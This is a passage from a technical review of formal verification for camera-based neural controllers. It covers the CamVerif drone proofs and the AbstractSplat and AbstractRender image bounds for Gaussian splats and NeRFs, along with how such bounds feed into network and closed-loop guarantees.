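| Same road, 3 cm cube | 39 | 10.5 m | hung | 1 h 3 min | unsafe | 161 of 1,173 |
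| Road | 186 | 10.5 m | 18 min | 9 min | safe | 24 of 36 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | hung | 48 min | safe | 23 of 36 |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | hung | 1 h 4 min | safe | 18 of 27 |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | hung | 35 h 37 min | safe | 81 of 654 |
| London | 68,400 | 10.5 m | hung | 82 h 25 min | safe | 0 of 1,209 |

CamVerif finished on all 11 of the larger scenes where, by the paper's count, AirVerif hung. The paper's table actually has 12 scenes with over 700 edges on which AirVerif hung, plus the 3 cm cube on the small road, and CamVerif reached a verdict on those too. CamVerif is faster because it spends less time on each region. In the scene with 5,187 edges, AirVerif had needed over nine hours for 22 cells, while CamVerif computed the first interval image in three minutes.

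On the 15 tests that both tools finished, neither is clearly better. AirVerif was much faster in five, CamVerif in four, and the other six were close. Interval images can do badly, as on the 39-edge road, where CamVerif encountered three false collisions and had to split the starting region into as many as 240 pieces to rule them out. It took 90 times as long as AirVerif. The same road is unsafe for a starting cube with 3 cm sides, so a "safe" verdict for a 1 cm cube gives little assurance about a drone that starts two centimetres away.

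The interval images ruled out 35.63% of the directions on average across the scenes. In 12 of the 28 finished runs, they left exactly one command at every region, so they were as useful there as exact images. They ruled out the smallest share in the longest runs, so the total over all 28 runs is lower, at 1,421 of 9,573 directions, or about 15%.

### The London proof

In the London scene, CamVerif had to allow all three commands in each of the 403 regions it examined. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the network's behaviour and would hold for any way of choosing among the commands. It shows that no sequence of left, straight and right steps from the starting cube hits anything before the finishing plane, even though such sequences can take the drone up to 6 m to either side.

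The verdict is correct, but it would hold for any command the controller gave, because the space in front of the drone is empty. CamVerif could have reached it by allowing every command and running only the collision test, without rendering any images. Testing for collisions first, and computing images only for paths that hit something, would have saved most of the three and a half days.

The published figures don't show why nothing was pruned. The interval images may have been too loose, the network may have scored several commands almost equally in a city outside its training data, or α,β-CROWN may have failed to rule out commands in time. There is some evidence that the images were loose. Li and colleagues reran the interval-image algorithm to compare it with their splat renderer and measured a mean pixel gap of 0.10 to 0.14 for the city scene, against 0.03 to 0.05 for the pine trees.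 A single interval image of the city took 26 to 29 minutes.

Without pruning, the number of regions should triple at every step, for a total of about 265,000 over twelve steps. London needed only 403, probably because left followed by straight ends in the same place as straight followed by left. Counting each combination of commands once, regardless of order, gives a total of 364, close to the 403.

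Even so, the number of regions grows with the cube of the number of steps. On the 36-edge road, the modelled drone covered 10.5 m in twelve steps of about 88 cm each. The real drone takes an image about every 33 milliseconds, so at 5 m/s it would move 17 cm between images and need 64 steps for the same distance. That makes up to 45,760 regions. At London's rate of about 12 minutes per region, that many would take over a year.

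Distance was also the limiting factor in five further runs, three outdoors and two in the warehouse, all with the finishing plane 25.5 m away. All five were still undecided after 20 hours. In four of them, CamVerif had ruled out two to four false collisions, which took 513 pieces in the pine scene. Habeeb and colleagues expect that CamVerif would prove all these scenes safe given enough time, but their theorem guarantees only that it would eventually reach a verdict, which might be that there is a collision.

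## Bounding the rendering of Gaussian splats and neural radiance fields

CamVerif handles only scenes made of coloured triangles and a camera that never rotates. Few real places are available as clean triangle models, but Gaussian splats and neural radiance fields (NeRFs) can be fitted to photographs. Li and colleagues developed a way to bound the rendered images of such scenes over sets of camera poses that can include rotation. Their first program, AbstractSplat (March 2025), handles splats, and their second, AbstractRender (presented at NeurIPS in December 2025), also handles NeRFs. Both programs use CROWN to compute most of the bounds, but three rendering operations needed new bounding rules.

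### One pixel of a splat image

The 200 by 200 pixel camera from the runway example has a focal length of 250 pixel widths and its image centre at column 100, row 100. It views a round white blob with an opacity of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A splat renderer finds the colour of the pixel at column 130, row 100 in four steps.

The renderer first moves the blob into the camera's coordinates by subtracting the camera's position and applying its rotation. Suppose the blob's centre ends up 1 m to the right of the camera, level with it and 10 m ahead.

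The renderer then flattens the blob onto the image. The pinhole formula puts the centre in column 125. The blob's shape, a 3 by 3 covariance matrix, becomes a 2 by 2 covariance matrix Σ that describes a flat smudge. Here the smudge is almost round, with a standard deviation of 250·0.2/10 = 5 pixels. (This flattening is itself an approximation of how a real ellipsoid would look, but the bounds concern the renderer's output, so it causes no error in them.)

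Next comes the blob's effective opacity at the pixel, which is

a = o · exp(−½ · (u − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (u − μ))

where o is the blob's own opacity, u is the pixel's position and μ is the centre of the smudge. For a round smudge, the expression after the ½ is just the squared distance in standard deviations. The pixel is 5 pixels from the centre, or one standard deviation, so a = 0.8·exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.49.

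Finally, the renderer sorts the blobs by depth and blends them from front to back:

colour = a₁·c₁ + (1 − a₁)·a₂·c₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)·a₃·c₃ + …

Each blob contributes its colour c, weighted by its effective opacity and by the fraction of light that the blobs in front let through. If a dark grey blob (c = 0.2) with an effective opacity of 0.5 is behind the white one, and there are no other blobs, the pixel's value is 0.49 + 0.51·0.5·0.2 ≈ 0.54.

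Li and colleagues compute bounds for a simplified renderer in which each blob has one fixed colour. Splat scenes normally let a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction to reproduce highlights and reflections.

### The same pixel for a set of poses

If the camera can be anywhere up to 10 cm further right, the blob is between 0.9 and 1 m to the camera's right, the smudge's centre lies between columns 122.5 and 125, and the pixel is between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from that centre. The effective opacity is then between about 0.26 and 0.49.

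Besides these two end values, the programs keep linear formulas in the pose that bound every intermediate quantity above and below, as in the abstract images with lines. As with 1/z, a chord bounds the exponential from above and a tangent from below. For the exponents in this example, which run from −1.125 to −0.5, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint differ by at most 0.025.

The soundness proof goes through the renderer line by line. For any pose in the set, if the true inputs to a line are within their bounds, its true output is too, because CROWN's rules (or the new ones) guarantee this for every operation. The pixel's true colour is therefore within the final bounds.

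The obvious bounds are too loose for three operations: the matrix inverse Σ⁻¹ in the effective opacity, and the sorting and the long sum of products in the blending.

### Inverting a matrix without dividing by it

The standard formula for the inverse of a 2 by 2 matrix with p and s on the diagonal and q and r off it is

1/(p·s − q·r) · [s, −q; −r, p]

Li and colleagues give an example in which p lies between 0.6 and 0.9, s between 0.9 and 1.3, and q and r between −0.02 and 0.02. (Both papers print one of the lower limits as −0.2, but the results they report fit only −0.02.) The top left entry of the inverse is s/(p·s − q·r). Since q·r is tiny, this is almost exactly 1/p, so it lies between 1.11 and 1.67. Interval arithmetic gives 0.77 to 2.41 because it treats the s in the numerator and the s in the denominator as unrelated numbers, which is the dependency problem again, made worse by division.

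AbstractSplat and AbstractRender replace the division with a Taylor series. For an ordinary number it works like this. Let x lie between 0.6 and 0.9, take the midpoint 0.75 as a reference, and write e = 1 − x/0.75, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Then

1/x = (1/0.75) · (1 + e + e² + e³ + …)

Cutting the series off after e² leaves an error of at most (1/0.75)·0.2³/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.013, and cutting it off after e⁸ leaves less than a millionth. The truncated sum contains only additions and multiplications, which CROWN bounds more tightly than division. Widening the bounds by the maximum leftover error on each side accounts for the omitted terms.

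For matrices, X₀ is the matrix in the middle of the range and E = I − X·X₀⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse is X₀⁻¹·(I + E + E² + …), and the error after the k-th power is at most

‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖E‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖E‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. AbstractSplat uses k = 8 unless told otherwise. In Li and colleagues' example, ‖E‖ is never more than 0.28, so the margin is about 0.00002. The series converges only if ‖E‖ is below 1, and where the range is too wide for that, the program splits it.

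To compare the methods, Li and colleagues take the difference between the upper and the lower bound of the inverse and compute the size of that matrix with the same norm. Sampling gives 0.66, which agrees with a direct calculation of the true extremes. The Taylor method gives 0.70 and the standard formula 1.22. (Plain interval arithmetic on the standard formula would give about 2.0, so the 1.22 presumably already has the benefit of linear bounds.)

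AbstractSplat also postpones dividing by depth. The pinhole formula and the projection of the 3D Gaussian to 2D both contain such divisions. The program removes them by scaling the size of the 2D Gaussian and the pixel's offset from its center by the square of the depth. These factors cancel in the exponent, so the only division left is in the matrix inverse.

### Thin blobs

The Taylor series does not help much when the matrix is nearly singular, meaning that p·s − q·r is close to zero. Long, thin smudges have such matrices, and fitted scenes contain many of these smudges.

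Li and colleagues give an example of one Gaussian in a scene of a Lego bulldozer. Its projection in the image is about seven times as long as it is wide. The entries of the projection's covariance matrix are about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.35, and they vary by at most 1.2% as the camera moves. Inverting the matrix requires dividing by its determinant, which is the difference between two numbers near 0.11 and 0.10, so a 1% variation in each can change the determinant by a large fraction. As a result, the top left entry of the inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9.

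The effect on the picture is large. At a point one unit from the smudge's centre along both axes, roughly in the smudge's long direction, the exponent depends on the sum of all four entries of the inverse, two of which are negative. At the middle of the range that sum is about 3, and the smudge has about a fifth of its full opacity there. Adding up the printed bounds entry by entry gives anything from −23 to 29. Negative sums are impossible, but even without them the smudge could be anywhere from full opacity to invisible at that point.

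Li and colleagues tighten the bounds by retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs. For a camera that turns by up to 0.005 radians (0.3°), the bulldozer's lower and upper images are much closer together after retraining, but they give no figures for the improvement. Retraining also changes the scene, so it is a real fix only if the new scene matches the photographs about as well as the old one did.

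### Which blob is in front

Sorting is awkward because a blob with an uncertain depth also has an uncertain place in the order. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two white blobs, one with effective opacity 0.8 at depth x and the other with effective opacity 0.5 at depth x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1.

The first blob's depth is between −1 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, either could be in front, so the opacity at both the front and back of the list is only known to lie between 0.5 and 0.8. The blended value is then bounded between 0.5 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5·0.8 = 1.2, although the true value is 0.9 for every x. The upper bound is brighter than white because the calculation has in effect counted the more opaque blob twice. When red, green and blue blobs might each be the nearest, the same double counting can make the upper bound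 white.

The new rule does away with the list. Instead of asking what place each blob has, it asks, for every pair, whether one is in front of the other:

colour = Σᵢ aᵢ·cᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·Ind(dᵢ − dⱼ))

Here dᵢ is the depth of blob i, and Ind is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The factor for blob j therefore dims blob i only if j is in front of it. For fixed depths, this gives the same colour as sorting. For the white blobs, the difference in depth is x − (x + 1) = −1 for every x, so the first blob is always in front and the value is exactly 0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.9.

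(It matters that the product contains aⱼ, the opacity of the blob in front. The proofs in both appendices print aᵢ there. With the blob's own opacity, the example would give 0.8 + 0.5·0.5 = 1.05, so the version in the algorithm listings is the right one. The formula also needs the depths to differ, since two blobs at exactly the same depth would not dim each other at all, though this hardly ever happens in a fitted scene.)

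In a second example, Li and colleagues place a red, a green and a blue blob in front of a camera that can move by 0.3 along each axis. At one pixel, the upper bound on red is 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with the pairwise rule. The highest red value in their samples is 0.574.

If the camera doesn't turn, the depth order of the blobs never changes, just as with whole triangles, and the pairwise rule works best. When the camera turns, some pairs can swap, and the rule gives no improvement for them. For example, if the order of the two white blobs is unknown, a bound that treats the two Ind terms separately allows the first blob to contribute between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The total is then between 0.5 and 1.3, which is wider than the range from sorting. The method still works in practice because a small turn can swap only blobs that overlap at nearly the same depth,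 so most pairs in a small cell of poses have a definite order.

A swap also makes the real image jump. If the first blob is white and the second black, the pixel's value is 0.8 with the white one in front and 0.4 with the black one in front, with no values in between. As with the edge that crosses a row of pixels, partitioning confines the jump to the cells where it happens but does not remove it.

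### Blending from the back

Even when the order is certain, the blending formula is hard to bound tightly. The opacity a₁ appears in every term of the sum, a₂ in every term but one, and so on. Bounding each term separately allows a₁ to be large in one term and small in the next.

AbstractRender rewrites the sum so that it handles each opacity once. Start with the colour 0 behind everything, take the blobs or sample points from the farthest to the nearest, and at each one replace the colour by

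a·c + (1 − a)·(colour so far)

The recursive formula is the same sum with common factors taken out. Li and colleagues test it on five points with colours 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 from front to back, and opacities 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, each uncertain by 0.1 either way. The original formula gives a range from 0.780 to 1.029, and the recursive one gives 0.826 to 0.926. Ten thousand random samples range from 0.831 to 0.922.

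The recursive range is exact, up to rounding. Each step mixes a point's own colour with the colour behind it, so the result is highest when the colour behind is highest and the opacity is at one end of its range. Working through the five points this way gives true extremes of 0.8266 and 0.9256. Sampling missed these extremes because it is unlikely to draw five opacities that are all at the ends of their ranges.

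The rewriting needs a fixed order, which a NeRF has. A NeRF renderer places a fixed number N of sample points at fixed distances along each pixel's ray of length L, and a point with density σ has an opacity of 1 − exp(−σ·L/N). For example, if the density is 2 per metre and the points are 10 cm apart, each point has an opacity of 0.18. When the camera moves or turns, the whole ray moves with it, so the points stay in the same order. Ordinary neural networks compute the density and colour at each point, and CROWN was designed to bound such networks. A NeRF therefore needs neither the matrix inverse nor the pairwise rule.

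Splats keep a fixed depth order only while the camera doesn't turn. For rotations, AbstractRender has to use the pairwise rule, which involves many products. The recursion takes longer because it must finish bounding one point before it starts on the next, and Li and colleagues find it most worthwhile for sums of more than 1,000 terms.

### How tight the images are

AbstractRender's image bounds are sound but often loose. The table lists the computed and sampled mean pixel gaps (at most 1.73) and the running time on one A100 graphics card.

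| Scene | Camera range | Image size | Splats | NeRF | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 5.7° of yaw | 80 × 80 | 0.51 (22 min) | 0.40 (25 min) | 0.22 |
| Chair | 5.7° of yaw | 50 × 50 | 0.46 (17 min) | 0.40 (20 min) | 0.40 |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 50 × 50 | 0.19 (5 min) | 0.16 (6 min) | 0.13 |
| Street with pine trees | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 0.47 (24 min) | 0.36 (28 min) | 0.18 |
| Airport | 1.7° of roll | 160 × 160 | 0.59 (30 min) | 0.51 (43 min) | 0.22 |
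| Garden | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 0.53 (20 min) | 0.37 (11 min) | 0.34 |
| Airplane | 2 m | 80 × 80 | 0.41 (16 min) | 0.33 (19 min) | 0.15 |

Across all nine tests, the maximum gap is at least 1.53, and it reaches 1.73 in four tests for splats and four for NeRFs. Much of this is real change, because the sampled maximum is between 1.21 and 1.72.

Li and colleagues report an over-approximation error of "up to 3%" in their abstract and make the stronger claim of "no more than 3%" on the project page. One way to calculate a percentage is to subtract the sampled mean gap from the computed one and divide by the largest possible gap. By that measure, only three of the 18 results are within 3%, all of them NeRFs (the chair, the drums and the garden). The splat version of the airport is at 21%, and its bound is 2.7 times as wide as the sampled gap. The 3% seems to describe the best cases, which is one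 possible reading of "up to", but it can't be an upper limit.

In all nine tests, the NeRF's mean gap is smaller than the splats'. Li and colleagues credit the recursive blending, and say that splats can't use it because turning the camera changes the depth order. That can't be the whole explanation, because in five of the nine tests the camera only moves sideways, so the depth order is fixed. The NeRF is also a separate reconstruction with its own flaws, and a blurrier scene has softer edges, which give smaller gaps. In the pine-tree scene, the NeRF matches its source images much less closely than the splats do. The paper's table gives a single sampled gap for both, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

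AbstractSplat's earlier results show that the tightness of the bounds depends heavily on partitioning the set of poses. In the six tests that Li and colleagues ran without partitioning, the computed mean gap was 9 to 20 times the sampled one. For a 5 cm sideways movement in the garden, the mean gap was 1.10, against 0.08 from samples, which makes the abstract image close to useless. For a turn of 0.001 radians (0.06°) at the airport, it was 0.40 against 0.02. In the seven tests with 10 to 200 cells, the ratio was between 1.4 and 4.5, partly because those tests cover larger movements, in which the image itself changes more. The maximum gap was 1.73 in ten of the 13 tests.

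Using more cells continues to tighten the bounds, but slowly. For the 10 m range in the pine-tree scene, going from 100 to 200 cells reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the pairwise rule, since each product adds a little slack and a pixel may need thousands of products.

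### Time and memory

The pairwise rule also requires a lot of computation. The pine-tree scene has 113,368 blobs, which make about 12.9 billion ordered pairs for every pixel. AbstractSplat splits up this work by cutting the image into square tiles, processing each tile separately, and taking the blobs in batches.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off on the pine trees with a 48 by 48 pixel image:

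| Tile (pixels) | Batch (blobs) | Time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10,000 | 283 s | 2.2 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 2,000 | 256 s | 10.0 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 4,000 | 162 s | 10.8 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 10,000 | 110 s | 14.9 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 30,000 | 91 s | 21.5 GB |

Memory is described as growing with the square of the tile's side and in proportion to the batch size, but the measurements fit this only roughly. Doubling the tile's side took nearly seven times the memory instead of the expected four, while a batch 15 times as large took only about twice as much. Beyond a certain batch size, further increases bring little gain because each tile has a limited number of blobs to process.

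For the 8 by 8 tiles, Li and colleagues list 189,054 blobs, more than the scene contains, presumably because they count a blob once for every tile it touches. That would be about 5,250 blobs for each of the 36 tiles, or 28 million pairs per tile instead of 12.9 billion, which explains why the program can finish. It also means that the program skips blobs far from a tile. A Gaussian never falls to zero, so the bound is sound only for a renderer that cuts blobs off in the same places.

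Abstract rendering is still too slow for images of a realistic size. At 96 by 96 pixels, the largest batch took 256 seconds for one cell of poses. If time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a 1,920 by 1,080 image would take 225 times as long, or 16 hours per cell.

The number of Gaussians is less of an obstacle. The largest scene in the AbstractSplat paper, the airport, has 878,217. The AbstractRender abstract gives a figure of "up to 1M Gaussians", while the largest scene in the paper's tables has 617,371.

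### Against interval images of triangle meshes

Li and colleagues also compared AbstractSplat with Habeeb and colleagues' program, which computes interval images for mesh scenes. They rendered two of the mesh scenes, the pine trees and a city built from OpenStreetMap data, and trained splat scenes on the resulting pictures. They then ran both programs at 49 by 49 pixels, allowing the camera to move by the stated distance along all three axes but not to turn.

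| View | Movement | Splats: time | Splats: mean / max gap | Mesh: time | Mesh: mean / max gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pines, first | 0.01 | 125 s | 0.07 / 0.74 | 222 s | 0.05 / 1.25 |
| Pines, first | 0.02 | 124 s | 0.24 / 1.54 | 251 s | 0.05 / 1.25 |
| Pines, second | 0.01 | 84 s | 0.07 / 1.36 | 110 s | 0.03 / 1.62 |
| Pines, second | 0.02 | 88 s | 0.14 / 1.60 | 120 s | 0.03 / 1.62 |
| City, first | 0.01 | 105 s | 0.11 / 0.66 | 26 min | 0.11 / 1.59 |
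| City, first | 0.03 | 111 s | 0.32 / 1.54 | 29 min | 0.14 / 1.65 |
| City, second | 0.01 | 108 s | 0.11 / 0.84 | 26 min | 0.10 / 1.60 |
| City, second | 0.03 | 104 s | 0.30 / 1.63 | 29 min | 0.12 / 1.65 |

The AbstractSplat paper reports a speedup of 2 to 14 times in its abstract. The runtimes in the table correspond to speedups of 1.3 to 1.4 times for the second pine view, about 2 for the first, and 14 to 17 for the city.

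On the mesh, the mean gap hardly changes when the camera's range doubles or triples, and the maximum gap is large even for the smallest range. On the splats, both are small for the smallest range and grow quickly. The difference comes from how the two renderers draw an edge. The few pixels that flip at a triangle's edge have their full gap however small the range is, and the rest stay exact. A blob fades out smoothly, so no pixel changes much over a small enough range. But the slack in the blending affects every pixel that the blobs cover, and it grows with the range.

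Li and colleagues answer that AbstractSplat is fast enough to recover tight bounds by splitting the range into smaller cells. These figures make that doubtful. A range of 0.03 along three axes splits into 27 cells of 0.01. For the first city view, 27 runs of 105 seconds would take 47 minutes and give a mean gap of about 0.11 in each cell. The mesh program covers the entire range in 29 minutes with a gap of 0.14. For the first pine view, eight cells would take 17 minutes to reach a gap of 0.07, while the mesh program reaches 0.05 in four minutes. So AbstractSplat is clearly better for very small movements in a complicated scene, and the mesh program is better for larger ones, provided that a mesh exists.

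The two programs also bound different images. Li and colleagues call the splat copies visually indistinguishable from the meshes, but a bound computed for a copy isn't guaranteed to hold for the original mesh.

AbstractSplat has no competitor for bounding camera rotation. It bounded both pine views for turns of up to 0.01 radians (0.6°) in about a minute or less, with mean gaps of 0.33 and 0.08. For the city, it bounded turns of up to 0.001 radians, with a mean gap of 0.51 in both views. If the camera has the same lens as Habeeb and colleagues' drone, a turn of 0.001 radians would shift the image by about a fifteenth of a pixel. The real image would hardly change, so nearly all of that gap must be slack in the bounds.

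The new rules are not specific to the camera, so Li and colleagues also run the programs with a fixed camera and uncertain blobs, such as those of roadside trees that may be slightly out of place. They also feed abstract images from AbstractRender to classifiers, object detectors and pose estimators.

### Work in 2026

Li and colleagues state in the checklist of their NeurIPS paper that the code is on GitHub, but their project page still marked it "Coming Soon" in March 2026. Without the code, it is hard for others to build on the programs.

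Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuantileGS* that AbstractRender bounds how far the rendered image can change as the camera moves, but not how far the rendering is from a real photograph. To estimate this second error, their method attaches two learned numbers to every Gaussian in a finished splat scene. The renderer blends these numbers as it blends colours to predict how wrong each pixel might be. The method then adjusts the predictions using photographs kept out of training. With a target of 90%, the error was within the adjusted limit for 89.6% of pixels on one set of test scenes, up from 69.6% before the adjustment, and for 92.1% on another. This statistical guarantee holds on average over pixels and assumes that new pixels behave like those in the held-out photographs, so a verifier could not simply add the limit to an abstract image and get a sound result.

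Work on complete vehicles has continued to use learned generators. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies an emergency-braking system with a small trained network in place of the camera. Its review of camera substitutes covers GANs, variational autoencoders, deterministic world models and hand-built geometric models such as NNLander-VeriF, but no splat or NeRF renderer.

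## From bounded images to guarantees about networks and vehicles

A network verifier can take an abstract image as its input set, so the bounds from a renderer can go straight into CROWN. Li and colleagues used AbstractRender's images this way to obtain guarantees about a classifier, a pose estimator and an object detector. Verifying a moving vehicle requires a further stage, because the network's output determines where the camera takes its next image.

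### When a cell counts as certified

A classifier gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. For a cell of camera poses, CROWN computes a lower and an upper bound on each score. Li and colleagues count the cell as certified if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. If the airplane score is at least 3.1 and no other class can score above 2.8, the classifier outputs "airplane" for every pose in the cell.

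A cell can fail this test even if the classifier is right everywhere in it. Let θ be the camera's position within the cell, from 0 to 1, and suppose the airplane score is 3 + 2θ and the bird score is 2 + 2θ. The airplane score is always higher by 1, but its lower bound is 3 and the bird score's upper bound is 4. This is the dependency problem at the last layer of the network. A verifier can avoid it by bounding the difference between the two scores, which never certifies fewer cells than comparing separate bounds.

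### A full circle around an object

For the classifier test, Li and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They moved the camera in a circle around a model of an airplane, car or truck, at a fixed distance and height. They divided the circle into equal cells, computed an abstract image for each and passed it to CROWN. They also ran the classifier on sampled views.

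The airplane's splat scene needed 62,832 cells. In sampling, the classifier was correct in 96.0% of them, and CROWN certified 74.5%. The run took 1,140.5 minutes, or about 19 hours.

That leaves two very different groups of uncertified cells. In 4.0% of the cells, sampling turned up a wrong answer, so no verifier could certify them, and only a better classifier would help. The other 21.5% are merely unproved, because sampling found no error and the bounds were too loose to exclude one. The same subtraction for the other scenes gives:

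| Scene | Cell width | Certified | Wrong | Unproved | Time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 0.0001 rad | 74.5% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 1.1 s |
| Car, splats | 0.0001 rad | 76.7% | 3.7% | 19.6% | 0.8 s |
| Truck, splats | 0.0001 rad | 31.9% | 28.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 s |
| Airplane, NeRF | 0.002 rad | 22.8% | 74.4% | 2.8% | 1.8 s |
| Car, NeRF | 0.002 rad | 42.1% | 24.1% | 33.8% | 2.3 s |

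The airplane NeRF has the lowest certified share, but verification did nearly all it could there, since the classifier was correct in only 25.6% of the cells. The camera was 36 m above the airplane, against 10 m in the splat test, so it looked down much more steeply. (The car's distance and height also differ between the two tests, so the table doesn't show whether splats or NeRFs are easier to certify.)

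Most of the unproved cells are probably fine. The view hardly changes within a cell this small, so if the sampled views get the right answer, the rest most likely do too, but sampling doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues describe the result as formal guarantees across a full 360° sweep. They tested that whole range, but the guarantee holds on about three quarters of the circle at best, mostly where the camera has a distinctive view of the object, such as the airplane or the car from the side.

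### Pose estimation and object detection

The pose estimator builds on GateNet, a network that finds the gates on a drone racing course. Li and colleagues retrained it on the airplane and the truck. Here the camera moved along a line, and a cell was certified if the estimated position was provably within 20% of the true one. For the object detector, a YOLO2-type network, they required a bounding box with confidence above a fixed threshold from every position in the cell.

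| Task and scene | Camera range | Certified | Wrong | Unproved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, airplane, splats | 6 m | 23.3% | 47.6% | 29.1% | 362 min |
| Pose, truck, splats | 1 m | 22.2% | 62.4% | 15.4% | 311 min |
| Pose, airplane, NeRF | 20 m | 37.2% | 53.3% | 9.5% | 82 min |
| Pose, truck, NeRF | 2 m | 70.0% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 53 min |
| Detection, airplane, splats | 6 m | 51.4% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 422 min |
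| Detection, truck, splats | 1 m | 42.4% | 52.8% | 4.8% | 367 min |
| Detection, airplane, NeRF | 3.5 m | 80.4% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 121 min |
| Detection, truck, NeRF | 1.5 m | 71.0% | 0% | 29.0% | 67 min |

In three of the four pose tests, the estimator exceeds the tolerance in about half of the cells or more, so the network is a bigger obstacle than the bounds. The 20% tolerance is also generous. The airplane in the splat scene is 174 m away, so if the tolerance applies to distance, an estimate could be off by about 35 m and still pass.

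The detection result guarantees only that the detector reports a confident box somewhere in the image, not that the box surrounds the object. The confidence threshold was about 0.45 for the splat scenes but only 0.12 for the NeRFs, so the NeRF figures look better than they would at the threshold used for the splats.

### What another dimension would cost

The airplane's splat test divides a full circle into 62,832 cells, each 0.0001 radians wide, which is about 4 mm of camera travel at a distance of 40 m. Each cell took 1.1 seconds on one A100 graphics card.

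That test varied only the camera's angle around the circle. If the camera's height could also vary by 1 m, and the cells also had to be 4 mm high, each cell would become 250 cells and the 19 hours would become 198 days. Letting the distance vary by 1 m too would multiply the time by 250 again, to about 136 years. Because the cells are independent, a thousand cards could do this in 50 days.

These estimates could be too low or too high. A cell that extends in three directions contains more varied images than one that extends in one direction, so its bounds are looser and it might have to be smaller. On the other hand, Li and colleagues used cells of equal size. Starting with large cells and splitting only those that fail would save a lot of computation wherever the classifier's confidence is high.

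At any given moment, the analysis only has to cover the positions the vehicle could be in, not the whole circle. A cube with 10 cm sides contains 15,625 cells with 4 mm sides, which would take 4.7 hours. If a drone's heading is also uncertain by 0.2° and each cell covers 0.0001 radians of heading, there are 35 times as many cells, which would take about a week.

### From the command to the next state

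The certificates so far concern single images. Li and colleagues call this an "open loop" pipeline in their conference slides, because the network's output doesn't affect the camera. To close the loop, a verifier propagates the bounds on the command through the vehicle's motion, as in the braking-car example, and then bounds the images the camera could see from the resulting set of states.

The errors can compound. Suppose a drone starts up to 1 m to either side of its intended line, and its controller moves it back by half its offset at each step, so the offset x becomes x − 0.5·x. After ten steps the drone is within 1 mm of the line. If a verifier bounds the correction separately from the offset, it combines any offset between −1 and 1 m with any correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so the next offset could be up to 1.5 m. After ten steps the bound is 58 m, because it includes cases where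 the drone is to the right of the line and steers further right, which this controller never does.

Keeping the command as a formula in x fixes this, as it did for neighbouring pixels and for the toy aircraft network. But the formula can't be exact, because the image bounds are loose, and they get looser as the set of positions grows. If the command's uncertainty is 0.6 times the set's half-width, each step multiplies the half-width by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The bound then grows to 2.6 m in ten steps, although the real drone converges.

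Partitioning can reverse the growth. Cutting the set in half at every step halves the slack in each piece, and the two results together reach out to 0.8 times the old half-width. After ten steps, the bound is 11 cm. With four pieces the factor is 0.65 and the bound 1.3 cm. So a modest improvement in the image bounds can decide whether a proof succeeds at all. (CamVerif's closed-loop proofs avoid this growth, since its cubes only shift.)

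### Choosing where to split

Splitting the ranges of several state variables at once quickly multiplies the number of cells, so it helps to choose which ones to split. Many verifiers halve the widest range. Geng and colleagues found this to be a poor rule for vehicles with cameras, because some variables affect the image more than others. For instance, a single still image depends on a car's distance to an obstacle but not on its speed, so narrowing the speed range does not tighten the bounds on that image.

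For loose cells, whose bounds are too wide, the method simulates a few runs and splits the variable that changes the controller's commands the most. For mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe states, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the safety margin between simulated runs, and cuts where the estimated margin crosses zero. A sound verifier still has to certify each piece, so a bad cut wastes time but can't make a certificate wrong. On the pole-balancing task with four state variables, the method left 8.18% undecided, compared with 21.88% for halving every variable in the same time.

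Another remedy is to bound several steps in one calculation. This keeps the relations between steps that a box loses, but takes much longer, so Akinwande and colleagues reserve it for cells that splitting leaves undecided. If that fails, they work backwards from the unsafe states and try to show that the forward set can't reach them in the remaining steps. On an emergency-braking benchmark with a learned generator as the camera, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. Their combined procedure decided all of it, proving each cell safe or finding a failing run in it.

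### Scenes made of moving cut-outs

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) performs closed-loop verification without a learned generator or a 3D scene. It treats the image as a stack of flat cut-outs that can each rotate and shift independently.

One example is Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two linked arms. The first arm rotates by its joint angle. The second rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first. Suppose the first arm is 30 pixels long and its angle is between 45° and 50°. The arm's end is then between 19.3 and 21.2 pixels from the pivot along one axis and between 21.2 and 23.0 along the other, so the second arm's shift lies within these ranges.

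The method has four steps:

1. For each cut-out, an existing tool called DeepG computes linear bounds on every pixel's colour, and on a mask that shows how far the cut-out covers the pixel. It works much like Cohen and colleagues' method.
2. A modified version of CROWN combines the layers from back to front. Each layer replaces the colour so far with mask · own colour + (1 − mask) · colour so far, the formula that AbstractRender uses for the points along a NeRF ray.
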